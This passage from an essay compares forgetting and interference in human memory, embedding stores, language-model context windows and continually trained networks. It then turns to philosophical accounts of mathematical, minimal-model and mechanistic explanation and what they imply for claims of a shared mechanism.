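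In the animals studied, the rate of forgetting depends on molecules and cells that respond to arousal, sleep and new learning. An embedding store contains nothing like these processes. It imitates their result with a time weight, chosen by a researcher, that makes memories less effective with age. If such processes cause much of human forgetting, a store could match the human curve without containing its main cause.

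The balance between decay and interference may also vary across brain regions. Oliver Hardt, Karim Nader and Lynn Nadel argued in 2013 that decay matters more in the hippocampus, because pattern separation keeps similar memories apart there. They expected more interference in the neocortex, where similar memories share more cells. On this view, the embedding experiments model memory for general meaning better than memory for particular events.

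In networks of neurons, the three causes are also hard to separate. *Forgetting Leads to Chaos in Attractor Networks* (Pereira-Obilinovic, Aljadeff and Brunel, 2023) studies a model related to the Hopfield network. Each time the network learns a pattern, it multiplies its existing connections by a number slightly below 1 and then adds the new pattern. Old memories therefore weaken only when the network learns new ones, however much time passes.

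When the network retrieves a recent memory, its activity settles into a steady pattern. With suitable settings, an older memory produces activity that fluctuates chaotically but still resembles the stored pattern. Once a memory passes a certain age, the network drifts away from it and usually retrieves a recent one instead. The random input that disturbs retrieval comes from all the other stored patterns, so competition generates the noise in this network, whereas the embedding experiments added noise separately.

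Without any weakening, all the network's memories are equally strong, and once it has stored too many, it loses them all at once. Weakening the older ones prevents this collapse but reduces the total number of memories the network can hold. This result agrees with the argument about the missing condition in the embedding experiments, that competition among equally strong memories can destroy them but can't make the old ones fail first. The model also predicts that neural activity should fluctuate more, and faster, when an animal retrieves an older memory, which researchers could test with neural recordings.

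### Proactive interference in language models

A language model's context window offers a cleaner case of interference, because its contents don't decay over time. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models a stream of changing values, such as "visual art: Braque" and later "visual art: Pollock". Each of 46 categories received between 3 and 400 values in mixed order, and the model had to give the latest value for every category. Each doubling of the number of updates lowered accuracy by roughly the same number of percentage points. Most mistakes were earlier values from the same category, but when interference became severe, models increasingly gave values that had never appeared.

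To test whether length was the cause, Wang and Sun kept the text constant and varied how many categories the model had to report. The accuracy of one model, Llama 4 Maverick, fell from nearly 100 per cent with two categories to below 5 per cent with 46. Length alone cannot explain this drop, but asking for more answers also makes the task harder in other ways. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) includes a better control. GPT-4o and several models with about 70 billion parameters made errors after 64 old values, but answered every question correctly when the text was equally long and did not change the value.

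Guo and colleagues also tested whether the model had lost the current value. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read this value from the model's internal activity. When Qwen2.5-7B wrongly gave an old value, the current one was still present in its activity, but the model did not use it. In these cases, the probe assigned the current value an average probability of 85 per cent, compared with at most 6 per cent when the researchers shuffled its training labels.

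Attention explains how this can happen. Suppose the current value has an attention score 1 higher than each old value. Against one old value it receives 73 per cent of the weight, but against ten it receives only 21 per cent, because the old values together outweigh it. In several model families, Guo and colleagues corrected most of these errors by redirecting attention to the current value, without retraining the model. As in Ryan's experiment, an intervention recovered information that the ordinary cue did not. This supports describing some errors in both brains and models as retrieval failures, although the interventions act on very different parts.

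People seem to limit proactive interference in ways that the models Wang and Sun tested did not. Wang and Sun cite a 2009 study by Oberauer and Vockenberg in which human recall stopped getting worse after a certain number of updates, apparently because people detach old values before storing new ones. People can also forget deliberately to some extent. When Wang and Sun told models to forget all previous values of a category, accuracy after 100 updates improved by less than 10 percentage points, and errors clustered around the values just before the instruction. Inserting a fake question and answer, as if an earlier task had ended, worked much better. Gemini 2.0 Flash then performed as well after 150 updates as it normally did after 30 to 45.

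Newer models handle simple versions of the task better. In a test by Guo and colleagues with 256 old values, GPT-4o gave an old value on 32 of 36 questions even when it could reason briefly first, while GPT-5 and a Gemini model answered all 36 correctly. But GPT-5.6 Sol got only 9 of 40 answers right on logs of 2,048 operations, and Claude Opus 4.8 got 18. Those logs required a model to work out the current state from a long chain of changes, so the errors may not come from competition between old and new values.

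People and models also differ in which direction of interference is stronger. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave 39 models the same kind of stream and asked for either the first value or the latest. With 300 values per category, average accuracy was 25 per cent for the first and 3 per cent for the latest. Every model resisted retroactive interference better than proactive interference, whereas people in comparable experiments usually show the reverse. The gap varied greatly between models. On a measure combining all levels of interference, OpenAI's o1 scored 186 for first values and 22 for latest ones, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178 and 170.

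Chattaraj and Raj acknowledge that the human pattern depends on the procedure, and Underwood's comparison shows that proactive interference can be strong in people after a day. Models don't all show the same pattern either. *M³Eval* (2026) tested memory for a video shown before or after a similar one. People answered 95 per cent of questions correctly when the similar video came first and 75 per cent when it came second, while most models scored about the same in both orders.

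The human result again does not separate interference from time, because a video shown first is also older at the test. Age alone has no effect on a model with both videos in its context window, so the model's errors must come from the content and order of what it has seen. In humans, part of the difference could come from decay, or from disruption of the first memory before it had stabilised.

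## Whether people and models fail alike on other memory tests

If a model shares a mechanism with human memory, it should resemble human memory in more than the effects that first suggested the link. Two groups of researchers have tested language models' memory for text in the context window, using tests on which people make frequent and characteristic mistakes. Other researchers have trained small networks on one task after another, which tests the memory in their weights.

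### Ten tasks that people find hard

Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (*Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, 2026) gave the same ten tasks to 50 people and nine language models. Unlike Centaur, none of these models had been trained on human responses. In the digit span task, participants repeat increasingly long lists of digits and are scored on the longest length at which they get two lists right. In the N-back task, they see letters one at a time and judge whether each matches the letter one, two or three places earlier. The word recognition task ends at the third mistake. In other tasks, participants study a story, a map or a set of recipes for making objects, then answer questions about it after it disappears.

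| Task | People | GPT-5.4 | Llama 3 8B | GPT-5.4 with four memory slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit span | 6.9 | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| Digit span, in reverse order | 5.9 | 20 | 9.1 | 12 |
| N-back, correct answers | 87% | 93% | 72% | 95% |
| Word recognition, correct answers before the end | 34 | 100 | 42 | 19 |
| Tracking who lives where, number of people | 6.8 | 8.8 | 10 | 8.7 |
| Map questions, out of 15 | 11.0 | 15 | 12.9 | 14.9 |
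| Recipe questions, out of 15 | 12.6 | 15 | 10.6 | 15.0 |
| Questions on a story, out of 10 | 8.0 | 9.8 | 9.2 | 8.6 |
| Questions on a factual passage, out of 10 | 7.1 | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Story recall, similarity to the original | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.66 |

People had an average digit span of 6.88, while every model reached 20, apparently the longest length tested. Most models were also close to perfect on most of the other tasks, although Llama 3 8B did worse than people on two of them. As in *CogBattery*, the digits were still in the models' input when they answered, but people could no longer see them. Stronger models now exist than the newest ones in the study, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but they could hardly improve on scores already at the maximum.

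Wang and colleagues then tried to make the models forget as people do. Asking a model to act as a human participant had almost no effect on digit span. Adding a reminder that people have limited memories lowered the spans of a few models, in one case to 4.3, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 still scored 20.

A more effective method gave each model an external memory with four slots, based on an estimate that people can hold about four chunks in mind. The model read the material, wrote notes in the slots and answered from the notes alone. This brought the digit spans of five models to between 7 and 9, but Claude Opus 4.6 still reached 20 and GPT-5.4 reached 19. These two presumably wrote about five digits in each slot, although the prompt described chunks of one to three items and forbade long runs.

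Wang and colleagues measured how human-like the models' scores were by calculating how far they would have to move to match the distribution of people's scores. They expressed this distance as a share of the possible range and subtracted it from 1. With four slots, the similarity of Llama 3.3 70B on digit span rose from 0.32 to 0.93. But similarity can also rise when a model's memory stops working. Llama 3 8B, also with four slots, could no longer repeat any list correctly, yet its similarity rose from 0.32 to 0.68 because a score of zero is closer than 20 to the human average.

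The individual mistakes are more informative. When people got one digit wrong, they also got the next one wrong 71.2 per cent of the time. Models that had been reminded of human limits did so 56.1 per cent of the time, and models with four slots did so 94.1 per cent of the time. The reminded models often gave a complete list with one or two wrong digits in the middle. Of their wrong answers, 87 per cent had the right length, compared with 55 per cent of people's.

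Models with four slots often gave the first few digits correctly and then stopped, so every later digit counted as wrong. People's memories don't fail this way. The models did because their designers had specified it in the prompt, which told them to start at the beginning of the list and accept that anything left over would be lost.

Wang and colleagues also showed GPT-5.4 the complete answers of five participants from either the digit span task or the word recognition task. Each set of answers made the model more human-like only on the task it came from. People show limits on both tasks without seeing examples. The model seems to have imitated the results it saw without acquiring a broader memory limit.

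Another experiment tested whether models could predict what people would find hard to remember, a more demanding task than matching their average score. A hundred people each read one version of a fictional biography and answered ten questions about it. The best model, Llama 3 8B with four slots, did only moderately well, identifying which of two texts people had remembered better in about 65 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The four slots did not help every model.

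### How shared facts confuse GPT-4.1

Cao and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and two smaller models on seven effects from memory research. GPT-4.1's results look especially close to human data on one test, in which it read 32 facts that each put a person in a place, then judged whether test items were old or new. Its accuracy was 99.1 per cent when each person and place appeared in one fact, and 91.5 per cent when each appeared in two.

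Psychologists use d′ to measure how well someone tells old items from new ones. It is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average evidence for the two kinds of item. For GPT-4.1, d′ fell from about 4.1 to 3.1 when the fan, the number of facts per person or place, rose from one to two. In a human experiment by Wayne Wickelgren and a colleague, it fell from 3.92 to 2.45.

A larger experiment shows that the model's errors come mostly from accepting new combinations of names it has read. Cao and colleagues invented names for objects and locations and gave each name between 1 and 20 partners. In each of five runs, GPT-4.1 read 980 pairs, then judged those pairs and 980 new combinations of the same names. It recognised 97.0 per cent of the studied pairs when names had one partner and 98.8 per cent when they had 20. Over the same range, its false alarm rate for new combinations rose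 from 16.9 to 52.5 per cent.

This result counts against an ACT-R explanation of the model's behaviour. By ACT-R's formula, raising the fan from 1 to 20 weakens the link from each cue by about 3, so the evidence for studied pairs should weaken too, but in GPT-4.1 it grew stronger. The model's typical odds of "old" over "new" rose from about 700:1 to about 4,000:1 for studied pairs, and from about 1:110 to roughly even for new combinations.

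Global matching theories, another family of memory models, predict this pattern better. In these theories, an item's familiarity is the sum of its similarities to everything in memory. At a fan of 1, a new combination of an object and a location partly matches two studied pairs, one containing the object and one containing the location. At a fan of 20, it partly matches 40. The sum can then be high enough to produce an "old" response even though no single pair matches completely.

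The human evidence is mixed. In a 1983 experiment by Lynne Reder and Brian Ross, false alarms rose from 9 to 22 per cent as the fan rose from 1 to 4, while recognition of studied facts did not consistently decline. GPT-4.1 showed much the same pattern. In Wickelgren's experiment, false alarms rose from 3 to 7 per cent, but recognition of studied pairs also fell, from 98 to 90 per cent. So although d′ fell similarly in Wickelgren's participants and GPT-4.1, only the people became worse at recognising studied pairs.

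Two features of the larger experiment complicate the comparison. First, all the test questions in a run stayed in the context window, and the false alarm rate rose from 12.7 per cent early in the test to 64.9 per cent at the end. Each question repeated the names, so the test itself may have made new combinations more familiar. Second, pairing each of 20 objects with 20 locations uses up all 400 possible combinations. The new combinations at a fan of 20 must therefore have come from somewhere else, such as other fan levels, which makes the figure of 52.5 per cent hard to interpret. However, false alarms began to rise at a fan of 3, where many combinations were still unused.

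### When a result counts as a match

Cao and colleagues classify five of the seven effects as similar in people and language models and two as different. That classification depends on the standard of comparison, and they use different standards for different effects.

GPT-4.1's false alarm rate of 11 per cent for critical lures has been counted as a match with human memory. Like people, the model accepted lures more often than other unstudied words, for which the rate was 5 per cent, but the effect is small. People accept lures about as often as studied words, whereas in each test the model recognised all 120 studied words from eight lists and accepted only about one of the eight lures.

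When nonsense strings replaced the people and places, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 99.4 to 96.8 per cent. It recognised fewer studied facts and accepted more new ones, as people do with made-up words. Cao and colleagues classify this as a difference between people and the model because the model was so little affected, yet they classify a similar result for lures as a match. Both results should count as matches if the direction of an effect is enough, and neither should if its size matters too.

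GPT-4.1 recognised facts less accurately when the list was longer. Cao and colleagues count this as a match because people recall less from longer lists, but they also explain that list length has little or no effect on people in carefully controlled recognition tests. Compared with human recognition, the closer equivalent, the model's decline would be a difference.

The model also recognised every word in lists of 12, whatever its position, while people recall the first and last words best. But this again compares recognition with recall, and position affects people's recognition less than their recall. The test may also have been too easy to show an effect of position in the model, and a harder one might reveal it.

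A fair comparison would therefore give people and models the same kind of test, make it hard enough for both to make mistakes, set in advance how close the results must be, and compare individual mistakes. By these standards, the rise in false alarms with fan is the most convincing match in the two batteries. It appeared in both human experiments and in GPT-4.1, and it helps researchers choose between theories. But global matching describes a broad class of systems that add up similarities, so this result supports a shared constraint more than a shared mechanism.

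### Learning one task after another

*How should a brain learn?* describes McCloskey and Cohen's 1989 demonstration of catastrophic interference. A small network first learned sums that involved the number one, such as 1 + 2. As it then learned sums with the number two, it quickly forgot the earlier ones.

A simpler case shows how shared weights cause this. A network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and gives the answer w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Task A requires an answer of 1 when both inputs are 1, and the network has learned it with both weights at 0.5. Task B requires an answer of 0 when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0. Training on B alone lowers w₁ to 0 and leaves w₂ at 0.5, so the answer to A falls to 0.5. Setting w₁ to 0 and w₂ to 1 would solve both tasks, but training on B doesn't raise w₂ because x₂ is 0 in that task. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* makes the general point that weights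 that solve a new task may not solve the old one.

Mixing the tasks during training prevents most of the forgetting. *Sleep prevents catastrophic forgetting in spiking neural networks* describes a network whose units communicate in brief pulses, as neurons do. After the network learned a second task, its accuracy on the first was 52 per cent, no better than chance. When training alternated between the two tasks, the network learned the second without forgetting the first. Developers of language models do something similar when they update a model, retraining it on its old material together with the new, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

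People don't usually need alternating training. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* points out that someone who has learned to sort fruit by size can learn to sort it by colour without forgetting the first method. In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) used this difference between people and models to develop a theory of the brain. They proposed that the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and then repeatedly reinstates them in the neocortex, which changes only a little each time. This mixes new memories with old ones, much as alternating training does. The theory also explains why damage to the hippocampus disrupts recent memories but spares older ones, which the neocortex has already absorbed.

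In this case, researchers learned about the brain from a failure that people and networks do not share. But avoiding that failure may not require two memory systems. *One system for learning and remembering episodes and rules* (2024) reports that a single system with spare capacity can learn and remember both individual events and general rules. The Transmitter's *How brains prevent ‘catastrophic forgetting’* (2026) describes a modelling study that suggests another possibility. Inhibition aimed at particular dendrites, the branches on which neurons receive signals, could let overlapping groups of neurons form without erasing existing memories.

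Petrova (2026), in *Scientists uncover a possible trade-off in how the hippocampus replays new memories*, reports a brain-imaging study in which replay during rest favoured general themes over specific details. The study suggests that false memories are a by-product of this process. If so, people may accept lures such as "sleep" partly because of replay after learning. Embedding stores also accept these lures, but they have no such process.

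### Similar interference in people and networks

People may be more prone to interference than the contrast with networks suggests. In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) compared 305 people with simple networks on the same task. Each person learned where six imaginary plants grew on a circular dial in summer and in winter. The same rule linked the seasons for every plant. For example, each winter location might be 120 degrees clockwise from the summer one. Participants then learned six new plants (task B) before a retest on the original six (task A). In task B, the rule stayed the same for some people, changed by 30 degrees for others, and changed by 180 degrees for the rest.

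Each participant had a matching network that received the same trials in the same order. The networks had two layers and only linear units, which made it possible to analyse exactly how they represented the plants. Both people and networks learned task B more easily when its rule was similar to the old one, but a similar rule also interfered with the old one. After a change of 30 degrees, the networks applied the new rule to the old plants, while after a change of 180 degrees they correctly returned to the old rule. Holton and colleagues found the same tendency in people, in both an initial sample and a replication.

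The cause was visible in the networks' activity. After a small change of rule, a network represented the new plants in the same two dimensions as the old ones, so adjusting the rule for one set also changed it for the other. After a large change, the network used two new dimensions at right angles to the old ones. It learned more slowly but kept the old rule.

People differed from one another more than the networks did. Of the 80 people analysed whose rule had changed by 30 degrees, 38 used the new rule at the retest and 42 went back to the old one. Holton and colleagues call the first group "lumpers" and the second "splitters", and could imitate both by changing the size of the networks' initial weights. Small initial weights produce "rich" networks, which represent the plants in a few dimensions that reflect the rule, while large ones produce "lazy" networks, which keep the plants more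 distinct.

| Measure | Lumpers | Splitters | Rich networks | Lazy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy on switching to task B | −0.06 | −0.21 | −0.17 | −0.43 |
| Accuracy for a plant with no winter feedback | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Accuracy for individual summer locations | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

An accuracy of 1 is perfect, and guessing gives about 0.5. Lumpers were better at applying the rule to new cases, but worse at remembering the individual summer locations, which they could not work out from any rule. They were also worse at remembering whether they had first seen a plant in the first or second half of the experiment (76 per cent correct, compared with 90 per cent for splitters). Rich and lazy networks differed in the same directions on all three measures in the table.

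This is stronger evidence than a match between two forgetting curves, because Holton and colleagues registered their main predictions about transfer and interference before collecting the data, and because the similarity covers several measures that could have disagreed. For example, a lazy learner might have been worse at everything. But the effects differ in size. Rich networks always used the new rule after a small change, whereas about half of the people did not.

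The match is also weak evidence about the brain's mechanism. Holton and colleagues had no recordings of brain activity, and they know of no direct biological counterpart to the size of a network's initial weights. Adding replay, protection for important weights, or separate modules to the networks did not reproduce the behaviour of splitters. The experiment took about 35 minutes, which may have been too short for the slower processes that protect human memories. Any learner, biological or artificial, that can reuse an old representation for a new task faces the same choice between faster learning and less interference.

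In a theory of larger networks, *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2026) found that a network's ability to keep old tasks can change abruptly at certain levels of similarity between tasks. This suggests comparing people and networks at more levels of similarity. Holton and colleagues tested only changes of 30 and 180 degrees, so their results don't show whether interference in people would fall gradually or suddenly between the two.

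### Temporary forgetting

Mixing old and new tasks does not prevent all forgetting. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars tested networks throughout training instead of only at the end (*Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, 2022). Even with leading methods for preventing forgetting, performance on the old task dropped sharply when a new task began, then recovered. They called this temporary loss the stability gap.

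The network with two weights shows how a model can temporarily get worse at a task it is still training on. Suppose it has learned task A with both weights at 0.5 and now trains on A and B together. Its answer to A is already correct, so the first correction comes entirely from B and lowers w₁. If that step takes w₁ to 0.25, the answer to A falls from 1 to 0.75. Errors on A then push the weights up, and the network gradually approaches w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, which solve both tasks. Lowering w₁ and raising w₂ by the same amount at every step would have kept the answer to A at 1.

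Full-sized networks behave similarly. In the lecture *Forgetting in Brains and Machines*, van de Ven (2026) reported that the gap appears even when a network continues to train on all its old material. A straight path from the old weights to the new ones would involve no forgetting, but gradient descent does not follow it. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) uses this to distinguish the gap from catastrophic forgetting, which occurs when training does not properly represent the combined error on both tasks. The gap comes from the route the network takes to reduce that error.

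The stability gap could therefore reveal something about how a system learns that its final performance would not. Researchers in Groningen and Leuven have asked whether people show this gap too. According to the Rijksuniversiteit Groningen news article *Vergeetachtig neuraal netwerk laat zien hoe mensen leren* (2026), they published their work in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* and think this kind of forgetting could help explain how people learn. In his lecture that March, van de Ven treated the question as open and outlined an experiment. People would learn one task, then practise it together with a new one. They would be tested on the first task before the new one began, soon after it began, and at the end. If they showed a stability gap, they would do poorly only on the middle test.

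Such a dip could also occur because people pay less attention to the familiar task while they learn the new one, or briefly confuse the two sets of rules. Finding no dip would be ambiguous too, because the brain might learn somewhat as networks do but have additional ways to limit the drop in performance. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation* proposes one, based on chemical signals that change how strongly neurons respond, and reports that a version of it reduces the gap in artificial networks.

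## Whether a mathematical constraint can be a common cause

Two ships can sink for the same reason if each was overloaded, even though no single event sank both. When Barman and colleagues write that people and embedding stores "fail for the same reason", they may similarly mean that crowding among related memories causes errors in each system. That is an ordinary causal claim, and it needs evidence from brains. But they also trace the errors to geometry itself, which makes the shared reason a mathematical fact rather than something that physically acts on either system.

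One literal common cause does connect people with embedding models. The models learned from text that people wrote, and people who associate "bed" with "sleep" tend to use the two words in similar contexts. Human associations therefore helped shape the embeddings, which may be why a lure lies close to the studied words in the model. But this cause comes from the training data, not from geometry, and it doesn't explain how either system retrieves a word.

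### Explanations that rest on mathematical necessity

Lange (2013), in *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?*, argues that some mathematical facts explain physical events without describing their causes. In his example, a mother tries to share 23 whole strawberries equally among her three children and fails because 23 is not divisible by three. Each attempt has its own causal history, but nobody needs that history to understand why she fails. She would still fail if the laws of physics were different.

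Most uses of mathematics in science are not like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* gives the example of Halley's comet, whose orbit takes about 75 years. The mathematics in that case works out the effects of a cause, gravity, so a different law of gravity would give a different answer.

Another of Lange's examples is closer to the comparison between brains and models. A double pendulum is one pendulum hanging from the end of another. Two angles fix its position, and because each angle returns to its starting value after a full turn, the possible positions together form the surface of a torus, or ring. The pendulum can rest wherever its potential energy is at a minimum, a maximum or a saddle point (a minimum in one direction and a maximum in another). On a torus, the numbers of these points always satisfy

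minima + maxima = saddle points

There must be at least one minimum and one maximum, so there are at least two saddle points and at least four resting positions.

A physicist could calculate the forces in a simple double pendulum and in a spring-driven one with uneven weights, and find at least four resting positions in each. Lange argues that these separate calculations would make the agreement look like a coincidence, whereas the torus shows why both pendulums had to have at least four. The forces still determine where the resting positions are and whether there are more than four. Similarly, a theorem about memory could explain why brains and embedding stores both make a certain kind of error without explaining how often either makes it.

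According to Lange, bees build hexagonal cells because natural selection favoured bees that used less wax, which is a causal explanation. Mathematics explains only the narrower fact that no other way of dividing a flat comb into equal areas would use less wax. The same distinction applies to false memory. To explain why people accept "sleep" about as often as the words they studied, psychologists need causes, such as how the brain represents words and how confident people must be before they answer "old". Mathematics by itself explains why a memory that meets the premises of the theorem about lures cannot avoid the error. This helps to explain human errors only if human memory meets those premises.

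### Why the mathematics needs a direction

Craver and Povich (2017), in *The Directionality of Distinctively Mathematical Explanations*, object that Lange's examples can be reversed. If Mary has shared her strawberries equally among three children, it follows that she did not start with 23, since 23 is not divisible by three. This argument is valid and uses the same mathematical fact, but it doesn't explain why she had some other number, which depends on how many she picked or bought. Craver and Povich conclude that natural facts, often causal ones, must supply the direction of the explanation. In this example, the relevant fact is that the children's shares come from the pile.

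The theorem about lures can also be used in reverse. If a memory that meets its other conditions accepts every studied word and rejects the lure, then the lure is not an exact average of the studied words. We can validly infer this about the lure's position from the rejection, but the rejection did not cause that position. The direction of causation is clear in an embedding store, because the program calculates scores from embeddings and answers from scores, but it is less clear in people. Someone who often thinks of sleep on reading "bed" might develop similar neural patterns for the two words as a result, and the association would then cause both the similarity and the memory error.

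Lange replied that in a genuine mathematical explanation, the empirical fact is part of what defines the task or arrangement in question, as having 23 strawberries is part of the mother's task. *Modality and constitution in distinctively mathematical explanations* (2020) argues that this reply is unsatisfactory because it leaves unclear what makes a fact part of the task or arrangement. Craver and Povich had already pointed out that a questioner can also build the reversed fact into the task, by asking why the pile that Mary shared equally does not contain 23 strawberries.

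They also show how easily a causal explanation can be made to look mathematical. A flagpole 10 metres high casts a 10-metre shadow when the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. If one takes for granted the pole's height, the sun's angle and that light travels in straight lines, only trigonometry remains. The same is true of explanations of forgetting. If one takes for granted a noisy cue, a crowded space and a rule that returns the closest item, errors follow mathematically. But a suitable spread of decay rates produces a power function with the same certainty and no crowding. The two explanations differ in what they assume about the memory, so the certainty of the mathematics is no reason to prefer either.

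Craver and Povich accept that mathematics can be part of an explanation. In a car engine, explosions push the pistons, and the geometry of the rods and crankshaft limits how that push can turn the wheels. A full explanation needs both. Andersen similarly argues in *Complements, Not Competitors* that causal and mathematical explanations support each other once one states precisely what needs explaining. On this view, geometry can be part of the reason for an error in both brains and embedding stores, but only together with the neurons or computer operations whose behaviour it limits.

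### Materials whose details do not matter

Physics offers a different model for the claim that unlike systems behave alike for one reason. When a sealed container of liquid and vapour gets hotter, the densities of the two approach each other until, at the critical point, the difference disappears. Water reaches this point at 647 kelvin and carbon dioxide at 304. Yet close to their critical points, the difference in density shrinks in the same way in both:

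density difference ∝ (fractional distance from the critical temperature)^0.35

Halving the distance from the critical temperature therefore reduces the difference by about 22 per cent, whatever the fluid. *Universality and RG Explanations* (Batterman, 2017) describes a 1945 graph on which measurements for eight fluids fall on one curve once each fluid's temperature and density are divided by their critical values. Magnets lose their magnetisation near a critical temperature with much the same exponent. Pierre Curie noticed in 1895 that the curves for nickel closely resembled those for carbon dioxide, according to *Critical-point universality and fluids* (Levelt Sengers, Hocken and Sengers, 1977).

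Physicists call this universality and can explain it. The simplest case is the Ising model, a grid of arrows that point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. Physicists divide the grid into blocks of nine arrows, replace each block with one arrow pointing the way most of the nine did, shrink the new grid to the old spacing, and repeat. Each round discards some small-scale detail. If systems that started out different end up with the same description, the discarded details cannot affect the exponent. Near the critical point, the exponent depends on the number of spatial dimensions and the symmetry of the ordered state. In the two-dimensional Ising model, it is 1/8.

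The Ising model helps to explain how water behaves, even though it looks nothing like water. Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, argue that such a model explains because physicists can show why the details that separate it from real systems are irrelevant, not because it has features in common with them. In *On "Minimal Model Explanations"* (2015), Lange objects that this account may reduce to the common-features account it rejects, since belonging to the same class is itself a common feature. Batterman answers that listing the common features doesn't show why those features matter and others do not. *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* adds that the aim is to explain a pattern found in many systems, not the behaviour of any one of them. Sullivan (2019) challenges the further assumption that explanations of universality are non-causal.

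Whoever is right, treating memory as such a case would first require a quantity that stays the same when the details change. An embedding store's forgetting exponent changes with the number of dimensions and competitors, so it does not qualify. Rescaling made the fluids' curves match, but it would not remove these differences in exponent if the forgetting curves are true power functions, because measuring time in hours instead of days leaves the exponent unchanged.

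The researcher would also need to prove that the remaining details are irrelevant. Barman and colleagues' formula for forgetting at long delays partly meets this requirement because it leaves out the overall amount of crowding, but it still depends on how unevenly crowding is spread across items.

A strong case that forgetting curves are universal would weaken the inference from similar curves to a similar mechanism. *Modeling Multiscale Patterns* emphasises that systems in one universality class can have very different causes and mechanisms. If forgetting curves were universal in this sense, systems whose memories decay might belong to the same class as systems whose memories crowd one another. The human curve would then be no evidence that crowding causes forgetting in the brain.

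Brancazio and Meyer (2023), in *Minimal model explanations of cognition*, doubt that cognition forms a universality class. They discuss oil droplets that move along chemical gradients, much as bacteria do. Without a universality class containing both, they argue, Batterman and Rice's account gives no reason to think that the droplets explain cognition in bacteria. The droplets can still show that a behaviour does not require the internal representations that researchers had expected to find behind it. Embedding stores similarly show that a system can accept "sleep" without neurons and without the idea of sleep becoming active during study, even if both are involved when people make the error.

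### Whether a model's parts must correspond to the brain's

David Kaplan and Carl Craver set a stricter standard in 2011. They hold that a model explains a phenomenon in neuroscience only to the extent that its variables correspond to parts, activities or properties of the mechanism, and the relations between the variables correspond to causal relations between those parts. The model may simplify and omit details, but without this correspondence it only describes or predicts the phenomenon.

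An embedding store meets Kaplan and Craver's standard only partly and provisionally. Its embeddings might correspond to patterns of neural activity, and its cosine similarities to the overlap between those patterns. Its rule of returning the highest-scoring item might correspond to competition between groups of neurons. But the weight that lowers an item's score with age has no identified counterpart in the brain, and the store's separate, unchanging copy of each item seems to have none. Under this standard, the store could explain some of the competition between human memories but not the whole forgetting curve.

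Chirimuuta, in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, argues against applying this standard to all of computational neuroscience. Her argument concerns standard computations that appear in many parts of the nervous system. One of these is normalisation, in which a neuron's response depends on its own input relative to the input of a larger group:

response = own input ÷ (constant + total input to the group)

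If the constant is 10, the neuron's own input is 20 and the group's total is 30, the response is 0.50. If all the inputs become ten times stronger, the response rises only to 0.65. Neurons have a maximum firing rate, and this computation lets them respond to a wide range of inputs without reaching it. Different biological processes can carry out the computation, so Chirimuuta argues that examining those processes does little to explain why it is so common. An efficient coding explanation does better because it shows why the computation is a good way to use limited resources.

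A supporter of Kaplan and Craver can reply that this explains why the computation is useful, not how a neuron performs it. *Explanatory autonomy of cognitive models* (2020) takes a position between the two, arguing that psychological models can capture real causal structure even when they are not mechanistic explanations in the narrow sense. For instance, the drifting context in the CMR model of recall might be a real cause of recall order even if it is spread over many brain areas.

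Barman and colleagues come close to an efficient coding explanation when they describe false memories as a drawback of the geometry that lets a memory generalise. If brains and models both benefit from placing related ideas together, both may make some errors as a result. But they call this "a tradeoff frontier, not a strict impossibility", and they have not shown how many errors must come with a given ability to generalise, or that human memory is near that limit. Even a complete explanation of this kind would not show that brains and models share mechanisms, because efficient coding explanations are most useful when the mechanisms differ.

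### Choosing the level of detail

Whether two memories are a case of multiple realisation or share one mechanism depends on the grain, or level of detail, of the description:

| Description | People | Embedding store | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps information and returns some of it in response to a cue | yes | yes | yes |
| Returns items that resemble the cue | often | yes | yes |
| Treats items with related meanings as similar | yes | yes | no |
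| Changes a memory when using it | yes | no | no |
| Stores memories in connections between neurons | yes | no | no |

All three share a mechanism under the first description, but only people have it under the last. A slightly more detailed description would give each person a different mechanism, since no two brains have the same connections.

In 1999 William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued that philosophers had exaggerated multiple realisation by describing mental states coarsely and brains finely. A hungry person and a hungry octopus were said to be in the same mental state, while any difference between their brains counted. It is easy to make the same mistake when comparing human and artificial memory. "False memory" is a coarse description that covers rates of both 20 and 80 per cent, whereas "neurons" and "silicon" are much finer descriptions. A fair comparison describes the behaviour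 and its causes in similar detail.

McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, add that physical details can help researchers find the right grain even if those details are not essential. People can play chess with carved pieces, coconuts or a computer, and someone who knows the rules can ignore what the pieces are made of. But an observer who is still working out the rules could learn something from seeing that the pieces in the front row all have the same shape, since those pieces also move the same way. Psychologists are in the observer's position, so both neurons and artificial networks may offer clues.

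A less arbitrary choice is the grain at which the same interventions have the same effects. Guest and Martin's clockwork and digital clocks both contain a regular oscillator, a counter of its oscillations and a display of the count. Doubling the rate of oscillation makes either clock run twice as fast, and making the counter skip every second beat makes either run at half speed. The clocks therefore share a mechanism at this grain, but not at a finer one, since only the clockwork clock stops when nobody winds it. A display that received the time by radio could match both clocks perfectly, but it would not share even the coarser mechanism, because it would have no oscillator or counter that set its time.

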